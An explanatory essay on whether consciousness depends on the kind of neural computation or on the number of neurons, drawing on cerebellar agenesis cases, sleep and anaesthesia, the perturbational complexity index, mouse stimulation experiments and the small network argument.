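# Kind of computation or amount of processing: what consciousness depends on, and how many neurons it would need

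## What does it mean to ask whether consciousness depends on kind or amount?

Theories of consciousness try to explain why some physical systems have experiences and others do not. According to many of these theories, consciousness depends on the kind of computation a system performs, so anything that handled information the same way a brain does would also be conscious. Other people think it depends on amount, by which they usually mean the number of neurons in a brain or how much information those neurons can process. The disagreement affects whether we should think insects, nerve tissue grown in a dish and computer programs are conscious, and how much a hen's suffering should count compared with a person's.

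### What the words mean

From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. People also call a creature conscious when it is awake, responds to its surroundings, or is aware of itself, but the question here is not about those senses. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in defining phenomenal consciousness by example. Vivid emotions and dreams are conscious, whereas the release of growth hormone and the brain's reaction to a picture that flashes by too fast to notice are not. As a teenager, Muehlhauser would sometimes twist an ankle during a game and feel no pain until the play ended some seconds later. The pain was an experience, but the nerve activity in the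 seconds before it probably was not, though he leaves open that some part of his brain felt the pain before he did.

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Its moral weight is how much its welfare counts relative to another being's. Muehlhauser imagines a fixed sum of money that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people. A donor who thinks they all have moral status still has to decide how much weight to give each. Muehlhauser's impression is that consciousness is the most commonly endorsed criterion for moral status. But it may not be enough, because he suspects he would have no moral concern for a creature whose experiences never felt good or bad.

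A computation is a process that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. The same steps can run on very different materials, so long division gives the same answer on paper and in a silicon chip. An algorithm is a specific series of steps. Two algorithms can reach the same answer differently, as when one pupil finds seven times eight by repeated addition and another recalls it from a table. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right kind of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever performs them. Muehlhauser assumes functionalism and compares consciousness with memory and attention, which animals and some artificial systems have. He notes that the view is fairly common among researchers but far from universal. A main competitor is identity theory, which holds that consciousness is a physical property, usually of nervous tissue. If that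 is right, copying the steps in another material might not copy the experience.

### Whether, how much, and how much it counts

An argument about brain size and consciousness may concern whether a system is conscious, how conscious it is, or how much its experiences count morally. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a biologist decides that honeybees are conscious because their brains run the right algorithm, which is an answer based on kind. She may still think that human experience is richer because it involves more neurons, which is an answer based on amount. She may also deny that richness matters morally, and count a bee's pain equally with a human pain of the same intensity.

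"How conscious" is the least clear of the three. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, separate the state of consciousness, such as being awake or under anaesthetic, from its content, such as seeing a face. The state seems to come in degrees, from coma through drowsiness to full alertness, and a standard index grades the depth of anaesthesia. But they think it unclear how far this intuition is correct, and they leave open whether content comes in degrees at all. Muehlhauser expects no clear line between beings that have some experience and beings that have none, much as there is no clear line around "life". A fuzzy border would not by itself place humans higher on a scale of consciousness, since biologists can disagree about whether a virus is alive without thinking that an elephant is more alive than a mouse.

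Some writers propose using neuron counts as a rough multiplier to compare welfare across species. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments connecting neuron counts to moral weight.

### Neurons and the two ways to wire them

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It collects input through fine branches called dendrites and fires when the input crosses a threshold. An electrical pulse, the action potential, then runs down a fibre called the axon and triggers the release of chemicals at the far end. The chemicals cross the synapse, the junction with the next neuron, and make that neuron more or less likely to fire.

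In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output and never return. The knee-jerk reflex is a very small example, triggered by the interaction of only two neurons, according to a review of invertebrate nervous systems for the charity Animal Ethics. A recurrent network differs in kind because it has loops, so a unit's output can affect its own later input. Two neurons that excite each other are enough to produce this difference, and once a stimulus sets them off, they can keep each other firing after it has gone. A feedforward chain of equally simple units stops firing once the signal has passed through, even if the chain is a million units long.

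### Four positions

The plainest reading of computational functionalism is that running the right algorithm is enough for consciousness in a system of any size. If a dozen neurons can run it, they would be conscious. One objection, the small network argument, is that a handful of neurons can meet a theory's conditions for consciousness, although few people would call them conscious. Defenders of the any-size view can accept that such a network is conscious, or they can add conditions to the algorithm until no tiny network meets them.

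The amount view is that enough processing produces consciousness, however the system organises it. A related view is that every neuron, or every computation, has a little consciousness of its own, so the total grows with the size of the brain. Shriver judges that few people hold this second view.

On the minimum-size view, consciousness depends on the algorithm, but the algorithm cannot run below some number of neurons. According to Animal Ethics, Colin Klein and Andrew Barron hold that the number of neurons matters only insofar as it affects functional organisation, and they think that an insect's brain has enough. The review is more cautious about smaller animals. Nobody knows which organisation consciousness requires, so nobody can calculate the minimum. The assumption that a brain has enough neurons becomes harder to justify as the number falls from a honeybee's million or so towards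 a few hundred.

Finally, consciousness may itself be a quantity of structure. Integrated information (Φ, or "phi") measures how much a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts. Adding neurons can raise Φ, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how they connect.

The minimum-size view is easily confused with the amount view because both can deny consciousness to very small systems. An electronic circuit shows how they differ. A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, which is off only when both inputs are on. Five NAND gates, correctly wired, can add two binary digits and give both the sum and the carry. Four cannot do this in any arrangement, so addition has a minimum size. But a million NAND gates in a row, each feeding both inputs of the next, cannot add, because the row can only pass on or flip the signal it receives. If quantity alone produced addition, the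 row should add very well. Its failure is what we would expect if addition needs both the right wiring and at least five gates.

The same goes for evidence about brains. Finding that a very small nervous system lacks consciousness would not help decide between the two views, since both allow it. A large mass of neurons with the wrong organisation is a much better test.

### Five theories

Most candidates for the right kind of processing come from five theories.

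According to recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, a perception becomes conscious when later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones. In global workspace theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, specialised processes compete, and the conscious content is whatever the system broadcasts from the winner to all the others. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system also has a representation of that state, called a higher-order representation. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who developed attention schema theory, proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and that this model is why people believe they have subjective experience. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with integrated causal structure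 and uses Φ to measure how much of it there is. Unlike the others, it is not a form of computational functionalism, because two systems that perform the same computation can differ in Φ.

The theories seem to differ widely in how many neurons they require for consciousness. Animal Ethics expects integrated information theory to allow consciousness with very few neurons and global workspace theory to require more. No theory is generally accepted. Doerig and colleagues describe dozens of very different theories with no clear winner, and Muehlhauser takes the fact that theories keep multiplying as a sign that the field has not settled on a shared framework.

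### Counting neurons, and what a count leaves out

Much of the argument about amount uses neuron counts, and many recent counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers break brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that contain a protein typical of neurons, count samples and scale up. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used this method to count the neurons in the fruit fly's brain, and Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, used it on the brain of one adult male African elephant. The usual mouse figure also comes from this method. For the honeybee, the review *Arthropod spatial cognition* uses an older count by Witthöft. The figure used for the chicken is actually for its wild relative, the red junglefowl, and Shulman, in *How are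 brain mass and neurons distributed*, credits it to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the human figure of 86 billion back to its data.

| Animal | Neurons | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm (*C. elegans*, hermaphrodite) | 302 | whole nervous system | Animal Ethics, citing Hobert |
| Fruit fly | about 199,000 | brain | Raji and Potter |
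| Honeybee (worker) | about 810,000 | brain | *Arthropod spatial cognition*, citing Witthöft |
| Mouse | about 71 million | brain | commonly quoted figure |
| Chicken (red junglefowl) | about 221 million | brain | Shulman, citing Herculano-Houzel |
| Human | about 86 billion | brain | Goriely, on the 2009 count |
| African elephant | about 257 billion | brain | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The 86 billion figure is an average over four male brains, and Goriely calculates that so small a sample only places the true male average between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a clear explanation for the gap. Older estimates for the fruit fly were around 100,000, half the count in the table, and *The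 Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000 for the honeybee. But these estimates differ by a factor of two or less, while the largest entry in the table is nearly a billion times the smallest.

The bigger problem is that a neuron is a poor unit of processing. The adding circuit suggests why, since a designer who can use other kinds of gate can build it from two gates instead of five. Neurons also differ in kind. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse tissue, reports that one type of human neuron in the temporal cortex has significantly more dendritic branches than its mouse counterpart. A dendrite can combine signals locally before they reach the cell body, so a single cell may do work that would otherwise take several. Some invertebrates also rely more on neurons that send graded signals instead of all-or-nothing pulses, and it is hard to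 say how many neurons of one kind equal one of the other.

The amount of processing also depends on how neurons signal to each other. Shriver lists the number of synapses, the distance between neurons, the speed of the fibres and synapses, and the rate at which neurons can fire. Firing uses energy, and smaller brains tend to have a higher metabolic rate per gram, which lets them do more computation in the same amount of tissue. Brain mass is no better as a measure of processing. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that the brains of parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass.

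Many neurons also do specialised jobs. About 430,000 of the honeybee's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process vision. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with roughly 16.3 billion in a human's. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons in the cerebellum may serve the trunk and the animal's very low-pitched calls. Larger bodies generally need more neurons for sensing and moving, whatever the animal's intelligence.

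An animal's range of behaviour corresponds loosely at best to its number of neurons. Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, whom Animal Ethics cites, compared catalogues that list 59 distinct behaviours for honeybees and 22 for moose. The comparison is only suggestive, because researchers do not compile such catalogues to a common standard.

Shriver still grants that adding neurons tends to add processing capacity, as long as each new neuron contributes, and that every cognitive ability needs a minimum number of neurons. But a smaller brain could in principle process more than a larger one. If consciousness requires a minimum number of neurons, that number will depend on their type and how they connect, so a figure from human cortex may not apply to a bee.

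## Which neurons, and how many, do mammals need for conscious experience?

The human cerebellum, which lies at the back of the head beneath the cerebral cortex, offers a direct test of the amount view because it has most of the brain's neurons but seems to matter little for consciousness. According to BioNumbers, a database at Harvard Medical School, it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, in only 10% of the brain's mass. The cortex has roughly 16 billion, and the rest of the brain has under a billion.

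Some estimates of the number of neurons in the cerebellum are lower. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, put the granule cells, by far its most common neurons, at 50 billion. Even then, the cerebellum has about three times as many neurons as the cortex. If consciousness depended only on the number of neurons, a person without a cerebellum should have very little of it.

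### People without a cerebellum

Very rarely, someone grows up with no cerebellum. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who went to her doctors about back pain. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had always had poor balance and had broken bones in falls, and her voice was flat and hoarse. The other patient, a 70-year-old retired mechanic, came in with headaches. His speech was very hard to follow, his walk was unsteady, and his mother had taken him out of school after the fifth grade.

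Some older cases are similar. Boyd, in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, traces the life of H.C., who died in London in 1939 at the age of 76. Anatomists dissecting his body discovered that only a small nodule of his cerebellum had formed. His death certificate lists him as a manual labourer. A neurologist who examined him in his late sixties found slow, slurred speech and a fair memory for events in his own life. Lemon and Edgley (2010), in *Life without a cerebellum*, discuss a woman, H.K., whose cerebellum was almost entirely missing. She never learned to read or write and had mild to moderate difficulties with planning, memory and attention, but she worked in an electronics workshop.

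Anatomists used to tell students that people could live normally without a cerebellum. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call this a myth, because every well-studied case involved both motor and cognitive impairments. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* describes one such woman, who could not stand unassisted until she was four or walk unassisted until she was seven. The cerebellum may also affect what people experience. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports that a 26-year-old woman without a cerebellum had an impaired sense of time.

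But nothing in these reports suggests that the patients lacked experiences. The accountant and the mechanic saw a doctor because they were in pain.

One reply is that a brain that grows up without a cerebellum may reorganise, so that other neurons take over the cerebellum's usual work. Lemon and Edgley note that damage to an adult's cerebellum causes much worse impairments than its absence from birth. Adult patients are therefore better evidence, since their brains developed normally. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, report that people who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum to a stroke or other injury have slurred speech and poor coordination, but do not complain that their consciousness has gone or diminished. This is strong evidence that a person can be conscious without those neurons. It does not rule out that an intact cerebellum has experiences of its own that the person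 cannot report, though no clinical evidence supports that idea.

Some recent work gives the cerebellum a larger role. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, a 2022 brain-imaging study, found that some features of cerebellar activity vary with a person's level of consciousness. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* found that anaesthetised animals recovered faster when researchers used light to activate Purkinje cells, a type of cerebellar neuron, and more slowly when they inhibited those cells. These findings suggest that the cerebellum can influence the state of the rest of the brain, but they don't show that experience takes place there.

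### Why the cerebellum might not count

The usual explanation is the cerebellum's wiring, which Diedrichsen and McDougle describe. About 40 million axons leave the cortex for lower parts of the brain, and most of them branch to a relay in the brainstem. Mossy fibres carry the signals from this relay into the cerebellum. Each granule cell there combines input from four or five mossy fibres and passes its output to Purkinje cells, each of which receives about a million connections from granule cells. Purkinje cells inhibit a final group of neurons, which send the cerebellum's output back to the cortex, mostly through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

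Each Purkinje cell also receives input from a climbing fibre, which fires at most a few times a second and changes the strength of the other connections. With repetition, the Purkinje cell's firing comes to predict when the climbing fibre will fire. If a tone always comes shortly before a puff of air to the eye, for example, this circuit can learn to time a blink so the eye shuts before the puff arrives, which H.K. never learned to do.

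Within the cerebellum, excitation mostly travels one way. Granule cells excite Purkinje cells but do not excite each other, so a burst of activity passes through and dies out. Neurons in the cortex excite each other in loops, both within an area and between distant areas. The cerebellum also seems to work in compartments, because its regions form largely separate circuits with different parts of the cortex. According to integrated information theory, a system like this has little consciousness however many neurons it has, and other theories that require feedback can allow a similar explanation.

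The contrast is not absolute. Some fibres run from the cerebellum's output neurons back to its granule cells, and several areas of the cortex can send signals to the same region of the cerebellum. The path from the cortex to the cerebellum and back is also a large loop. A theory that requires only a loop of some kind cannot easily exclude the cerebellum, so its defenders need to say which loops matter and why.

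A neuron is a poor unit of processing, so someone who holds the amount view could also object that counting neurons exaggerates how much processing the cerebellum does. A granule cell is tiny and has four or five inputs, while a typical excitatory neuron in the cortex has thousands. Counting connections instead might put the cortex ahead. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the number of neurons is what matters. It also needs a measure of processing chosen for independent reasons, not because it gives the right answer about the cerebellum.

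### The same neurons, awake and asleep

In dreamless sleep, the cortex has the same neurons and connections as it had a few hours earlier, but experience has stopped. A general anaesthetic can have this effect within a minute. So conscious experience depends on how the neurons are working, as well as on their number, type and connections.

Cortical neurons keep firing in deep sleep, so a shutdown of the cortex does not explain the loss of consciousness. The neurons alternate between active and silent phases about once a second. *Decoding the circuitry of consciousness* (Modolo, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) reports that during the active phases they fire at roughly their waking rate. The effect that one cortical area has on another changes much more. If researchers stimulate a small patch of cortex while a person is awake, the activity spreads through a series of distant areas, but during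 deep sleep it stays close to where it began. The paper describes a similar breakdown in communication between cortical areas under general anaesthesia and in some patients with severe brain damage.

An amount theorist could reply that the silent phases reduce the total amount of firing, but this works less well for epileptic seizures. In a generalised seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire intensely and in step. Tononi and Koch nevertheless list seizures, along with deep sleep, as conditions in which the cortex does not support consciousness, so more firing does not help if all the neurons are doing the same thing.

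Researchers learn that a sleeper had no experience mainly by waking her and asking. But sleepers can dream vividly while lying still, and someone who reports nothing may have forgotten, so some of the sleep that researchers count as unconscious could contain experiences. The reports are more convincing when they match a physical measure taken before the person woke up.

Being awake is not enough either. After severe brain damage, some patients open their eyes and sleep and wake in cycles but show no detectable sign of awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness. Modolo and colleagues link wakefulness to connections between the thalamus and the cortex, and awareness to connections between areas of the cortex. These patients may have enough connections between the thalamus and the cortex to be awake, but too few between areas of the cortex to be aware.

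### The perturbational complexity index

In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues turned the difference between a local and a widespread brain response into a single number, the perturbational complexity index. It measures how hard it is to compress the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The person being tested does not have to do anything, or even be awake.

1. A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the scalp and delivers a brief pulse. The pulse induces a current in a small patch of cortex and makes neurons there fire.
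2. Electrodes across the scalp record the electrical response for about a third of a second. The researcher repeats the pulse a few hundred times and averages the recordings to remove background activity.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It then fills in a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, and writes 1 where the response was clearly above the background and 0 everywhere else.
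4. A compression algorithm, of the type that shrinks computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the table. The researcher scales this count so that 0 means a completely regular response and a table of random digits scores about 1.

If the table has *L* entries and the algorithm finds *c* distinct patterns, the index is

PCI = *c* × log₂(*L*) / (*L* × *H*)

where *H* depends on the proportion *p* of entries that are 1:

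*H* = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A table with very few 1s or very few 0s is easy to compress whatever the brain is doing, and dividing by *H* corrects for this.

A brain gets a low score if its response stays near the coil, because most rows of the table then contain only zeros and the table compresses well. It also gets a low score if the response spreads everywhere but every area does the same thing, because the rows then repeat each other. The formula does not include the number of neurons, but a high score requires many areas to respond in different ways.

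Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, after which people often describe vivid experiences. The unconscious conditions were dreamless sleep and anaesthesia with other drugs. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error, but the researchers had chosen it using the same data, which makes the result less impressive. They then applied the cut-off to patients who could not communicate, and it correctly identified 36 of the 38 who were in a minimally conscious state, meaning that they showed slight or inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

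The cut-off also classed 9 of 43 vegetative patients as conscious. These nine may have had experiences they couldn't show, or the index may have been wrong about them, and there is no independent way to check. But the index's success with people who could report their experiences is good evidence that, in a human cortex, consciousness goes with activity that is widespread and varied. We don't know whether the 0.31 cut-off means anything for a mouse, let alone an insect.

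### When part of the cortex is missing

If the cortex matters most, we can ask how much of it a person can lose and stay conscious. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting a whole cerebral hemisphere. Patients usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose half of their field of vision, but they wake up, talk and go on with their lives. Fiez and Stoodley note that language can be remarkably well preserved even when a child loses the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, so about 8 billion cortical neurons must be enough for human consciousness, and the minimum is probably lower.

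Smaller losses of cortex haven't revealed a single spot that is indispensable for consciousness. *Neurophysiological mechanisms of implicit and explicit memory in the process of consciousness* reports that Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper saw extensive damage to various cortical regions in their epilepsy patients without any apparent loss of consciousness. This evidence was the surgeon's own impression. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* concludes that there is no evidence that any single region generates consciousness.

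People sometimes cite a more dramatic case, which Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in 2007. A 44-year-old French civil servant went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. He had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain, for which doctors had treated him as a baby. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull and that his brain formed a thin layer around it. His IQ was 75, and he was married with two children.

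The civil servant's scans can't establish that he was missing most of his brain, as popular accounts often say. They show the brain's volume, and fluid that builds up slowly can squeeze and stretch tissue without killing a matching share of its neurons. Volume is a poor guide to neuron number even in ordinary brains. Among the five elderly women in Goriely's analysis, a brain weighing 1,014 grams had about 72 billion neurons, while one weighing 1,403 grams had about 63 billion. The civil servant's case shows that a very misshapen brain can support consciousness, but we don't know how many neurons his had because nobody counted them.

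Children with hydranencephaly are born with most of their cortex missing and replaced by fluid, though the brainstem is usually present. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker observed children with very little cortex and argued that they show at least basic consciousness and social awareness. He thinks structures below the cortex, especially in the upper brainstem, can support this almost by themselves. If he is right, the minimum for a human being would be far below 8 billion neurons, since all the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum add up to less than a billion.

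Merker's argument faces two main objections. Some cortex often survives in these children, and it might produce any experience they have. The children also cannot describe any experience, so the argument depends on how observers interpret their smiles, cries and apparent preferences. A brainstem might produce these behaviors without any experience, just as it controls breathing. But accepting only speech as evidence would also exclude newborn babies and all nonhuman mammals. Merker's observations are a serious reason to doubt that consciousness requires a cortex, but they don't prove that it can exist without one.

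Other mammals give another reason to lower the figure. Tononi and Koch think that all mammals probably have at least some experiences, because their brains are so similar. They say only an expert with a microscope could tell a grain of mouse cortex from a grain of human cortex. If mice are conscious, then 71 million neurons are enough, which is less than a thousandth of the human number. But we have to infer that mice are conscious from this similarity, because a mouse can't tell us about its experiences either.

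### Detecting a handful of active neurons

Some experiments seem to suggest a much smaller number. In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to lick when a weak electric current stimulated their barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. They then placed a fine electrode beside a single neuron and made it fire a short burst. The rats licked slightly more often than on trials without stimulation, with an extra response in about 5% of trials on average. The effect varied greatly between neurons.

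Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose activity a mouse could reliably detect. They added two proteins to neurons in the barrel cortex, one that makes a neuron fire when light hits it and another that glows when the neuron is active, so they could choose which neurons to stimulate and see which responded. At first, the researchers shone bright light over the whole area, and the mice earned sugar water for licking when it came on. As the mice improved, the researchers dimmed the light and then switched to a laser aimed at 200 selected neurons. The 12 mice responded on 88% of these trials, and on 11% of trials with no stimulation.

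The researchers then varied the number of targeted neurons between 5 and 200. Slightly under half of the targets became active, so the researchers used the recordings to count those that did. The mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, which is about one in five million of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Their performance levelled off at about 37. Neighbouring neurons became less active at the same time, which kept the overall balance of activity within its normal range. So the mice seem to have detected a change in the pattern of activity, with little change in the total.

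In a later study, *Optoception* (2022), mice learned to use light stimulation in several other brain regions as a cue for earning a reward. They did better with more pulses, but in two regions a single pulse was sometimes enough. These results come from groups of only five and three mice, and each pulse affects many neurons at once, so the study does not give a number of neurons below 14.

The threshold also depends on training. Dalgleish and colleagues found that it fell as mice learned the task. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* describes an experiment in which a few thousand trials cut the current monkeys needed from about 50 microamps to 5. Training made the monkeys better at noticing a particular signal, but it did not reduce the number of neurons they needed to be conscious.

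### Why 14 neurons is not the minimum

The 14 neurons made a difference inside an awake brain with about 71 million others, so the experiment does not show that 14 neurons are enough for an experience. It gives no reason to expect any experience if a surgeon removed everything else and kept only those 14 alive.

The rest of the mouse's brain maintains the state of being conscious, and the stimulated neurons may change the content, which is what the mouse is conscious of. Researchers studying the neural correlates of consciousness look for the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for a particular experience, such as seeing a red patch. Those mechanisms are sufficient only in a brain that is already in the right state. The same 14 neurons could fire in the same way under a deep enough anaesthetic, and the mouse would feel nothing.

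The effect also spreads beyond the neurons that the researchers target. Dalgleish and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong stimulation of one neuron in the upper layers of the cortex activated about 2% of the excitatory neurons nearby and about 30% of the inhibitory ones. Most of that work used anaesthetised animals, so the figures may differ in awake ones. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, review evidence that a single cortical neuron can affect perception, movement and even the state of the whole brain, but say the mechanism is still unresolved. By the time a mouse licks, the signal has passed through many more than 14 neurons, including those that control its tongue.

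A lick might not indicate an experience. Doerig and colleagues describe experiments in which people are shown an arrow so briefly, with another image straight after it, that they do not consciously perceive it. The arrow still affects how quickly they respond to the next one. Similarly, stimulating a few neurons could change a rat's behaviour without the rat feeling anything. This is especially hard to exclude for Houweling and Brecht's rats, whose reactions to the stimulation of single neurons were slow and irregular. The mice in the later experiment responded more reliably, so it is more plausible that they felt something, but the experiment didn't test for that.

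To find the minimum, researchers would have to reduce the working part of a brain until experience stopped, rather than add activity to a whole brain. Brain damage sometimes comes close to doing this. Tononi and Koch discuss patients in whom one or a few isolated areas of cortex remain active while most of the rest is destroyed or silent. They ask whether such an area could have a limited awareness, perhaps only of sound or pain, and how big it would have to be. These patients can't report what they experience, and the complexity index may not be reliable for them because researchers set its cut-off using people whose brains were mostly intact.

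## How small a network can satisfy a theory of consciousness?

Experiments on mammals have not revealed the minimum number of neurons for consciousness, because nobody can remove neurons from a brain until experience stops and then ask about it. Another approach is to take a process that is enough for consciousness according to a theory, and work out the smallest network that can perform it. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) did this for several theories in *Consciousness & the small network argument* and repeatedly found that fewer than ten neurons would be enough. They concluded that the theories were missing something.

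### The argument

The small network argument has two premises:

1. For each theory that names a process as sufficient for consciousness, there is a network of a few neurons that performs the process.
2. None of these tiny networks is conscious.

It follows that the process is not sufficient, so the theory is at best incomplete.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Anyone can check the first premise by drawing the network. The second is harder to check, and Herzog and colleagues offer no measurement to support it. They describe the networks as ones "to which one would not like to assign consciousness".

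The argument only works against theories that claim a process is sufficient for consciousness. A process can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, whose theory supplies one of the examples, proposed that all conscious states are resonant states, but not that all resonant states are conscious. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They offer the argument as a benchmark for theories to meet, like the standard data sets that researchers use to compare machine learning systems. They do not think that consciousness is beyond the reach of science.

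### Two, three and seven neurons

If recurrence is enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other will do.

Other researchers have linked consciousness to synchrony, in which groups of neurons fire at the same moment. Three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony, so they would meet this condition too.

Grossberg's theory requires a slightly more complex network. In a resonant state, signals from the senses match what the brain expects, and the two keep each other active for a few hundred milliseconds. A small version has three input neurons, each connected to all of three competing neurons. A stimulus activates some of the inputs, which excite the competitors, and the competitor with the strongest input silences the other two. The winner sends signals back to the inputs expected from past learning. If the stimulus has activated those same inputs, the two layers keep each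 other active. A seventh neuron can control vigilance, which is how close the match has to be. According to Herzog and colleagues, these seven neurons are enough for resonant states that allow learning and working memory.

Some theories describe consciousness as a loop between perception and action. A thermostat has such a loop, because its sensor controls a heater through a switch and the heater changes the temperature that the sensor measures next. Two neurons can serve as the sensor and the switch. They form a feedforward network, and the rest of the loop runs through the air in the room.

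Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who developed a theory of this type, also require attention and planning. On their account, a driver handles most of a journey automatically and becomes conscious of a traffic sign when she needs it to plan her route. Herzog and colleagues reply that attention could be one extra input from a second group of neurons, which could also be very small. For cognition in general, they point to a basic calculator, which finds the square root of 2 better than most people can and is presumably not conscious. This reply is weaker because a calculator contains thousands of transistors, so it's an example of cognition without consciousness but not of a tiny network. Herzog and colleagues do not build a network of a few neurons that can plan a route.

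### Nine neurons and a measure of complexity

One natural objection is that these networks are too simple. In 1998, before Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory in its later form, he and Gerald Edelman worked on a way to measure the complexity they thought consciousness needed. They looked for a functional cluster, a group of neurons that interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest of the network. The cluster also had to have many different internal states.

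Herzog and colleagues meet both conditions using nine neurons in three groups of three, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Weakening the connections between groups raises the clustering score, and a designer can make them as weak as she likes.

Achieving richness requires a second trick. Suppose *p* binary digits describe each neuron's state, such as its firing rate or pattern of pulses. Each neuron then has 2<sup>*p*</sup> possible states. The three neurons in a group start in different states, then set their digits one at a time to the majority value. A tie is impossible because there are three neurons and each digit has only two possible values.

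For example, let *p* be 3, and let the neurons start at 110, 101 and 011. The first digits are 1, 1 and 0, so all three neurons switch to the majority digit, 1. The second digits are 1, 0 and 1, and the third are 0, 1 and 1, so the majority is 1 in both cases. All three neurons end up at 111, a state none of them started in.

The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second takes 50, and each later vote takes half as long as the one before. The total time for *p* votes is

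*T* = 100 + 50 + … + 200/2<sup>*p*</sup> = 200 × (1 − 1/2<sup>*p*</sup>) milliseconds

Three votes take 175 milliseconds and ten take 199.8, and the total stays below 200 however many digits there are. One neuron's state may reveal nothing about the others before the voting, but afterwards it reveals all *p* of their digits. The complexity score rises with the information the neurons share, so a designer can raise it by choosing a larger *p*.

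Real neurons could not do this for long, because a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond and the eighth vote has to finish in less than that. Electronic units could go further, and a computational functionalist cannot object to what they are made of. A better objection is that the three neurons end up as exact copies of each other, which is hardly what people mean by complexity. The example may therefore count against the 1998 formula more than against the idea that consciousness needs complexity.

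It is hard to find a simple mathematical property that only large networks have. Three neurons, each described by one equation, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. A single neuron described by three equations can do the same.

### Ten billion neurons in a row

To test whether consciousness depends on having enough neurons, Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to the neighbours on its left and right. They see no obvious reason why this row should be any better at producing consciousness than a row of three. If they are right, a theory that fails for small networks cannot be fixed just by requiring more neurons.

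The example works against the plain amount view, but it doesn't show that long rows can do no more than short ones. In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof about a row of cells that are either on or off. Every cell follows the same simple rule, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Cook showed that such a row can in principle carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern and enough cells, which means many more than three. So a computational functionalist could say that a row of ten billion neurons might be conscious if it ran the right algorithm, and that length matters only because a row of three is too short to run it.

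Doerig and colleagues give an example that avoids this problem. If millions of neurons all do the same thing, the whole network behaves like a single neuron, and adding more changes nothing. A generalised epileptic seizure comes fairly close to this in a real brain.

### A test of 13 theories

In 2020, Herzog returned to the argument with Adrien Doerig and Aaron Schurger and made it part of a checklist for theories of consciousness. The checklist has four criteria:

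1. The theory should explain cases in which the same kind of processing is sometimes conscious and sometimes not. In masking, for instance, people see a brief image or miss it depending on how soon another image follows.
2. It should survive the unfolding argument, which starts from the fact that a feedforward network can reproduce the input and output of any recurrent one.
3. It should say whether tiny networks are conscious and, if they are, why a human brain does not contain billions of separate consciousnesses.
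4. It should say which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

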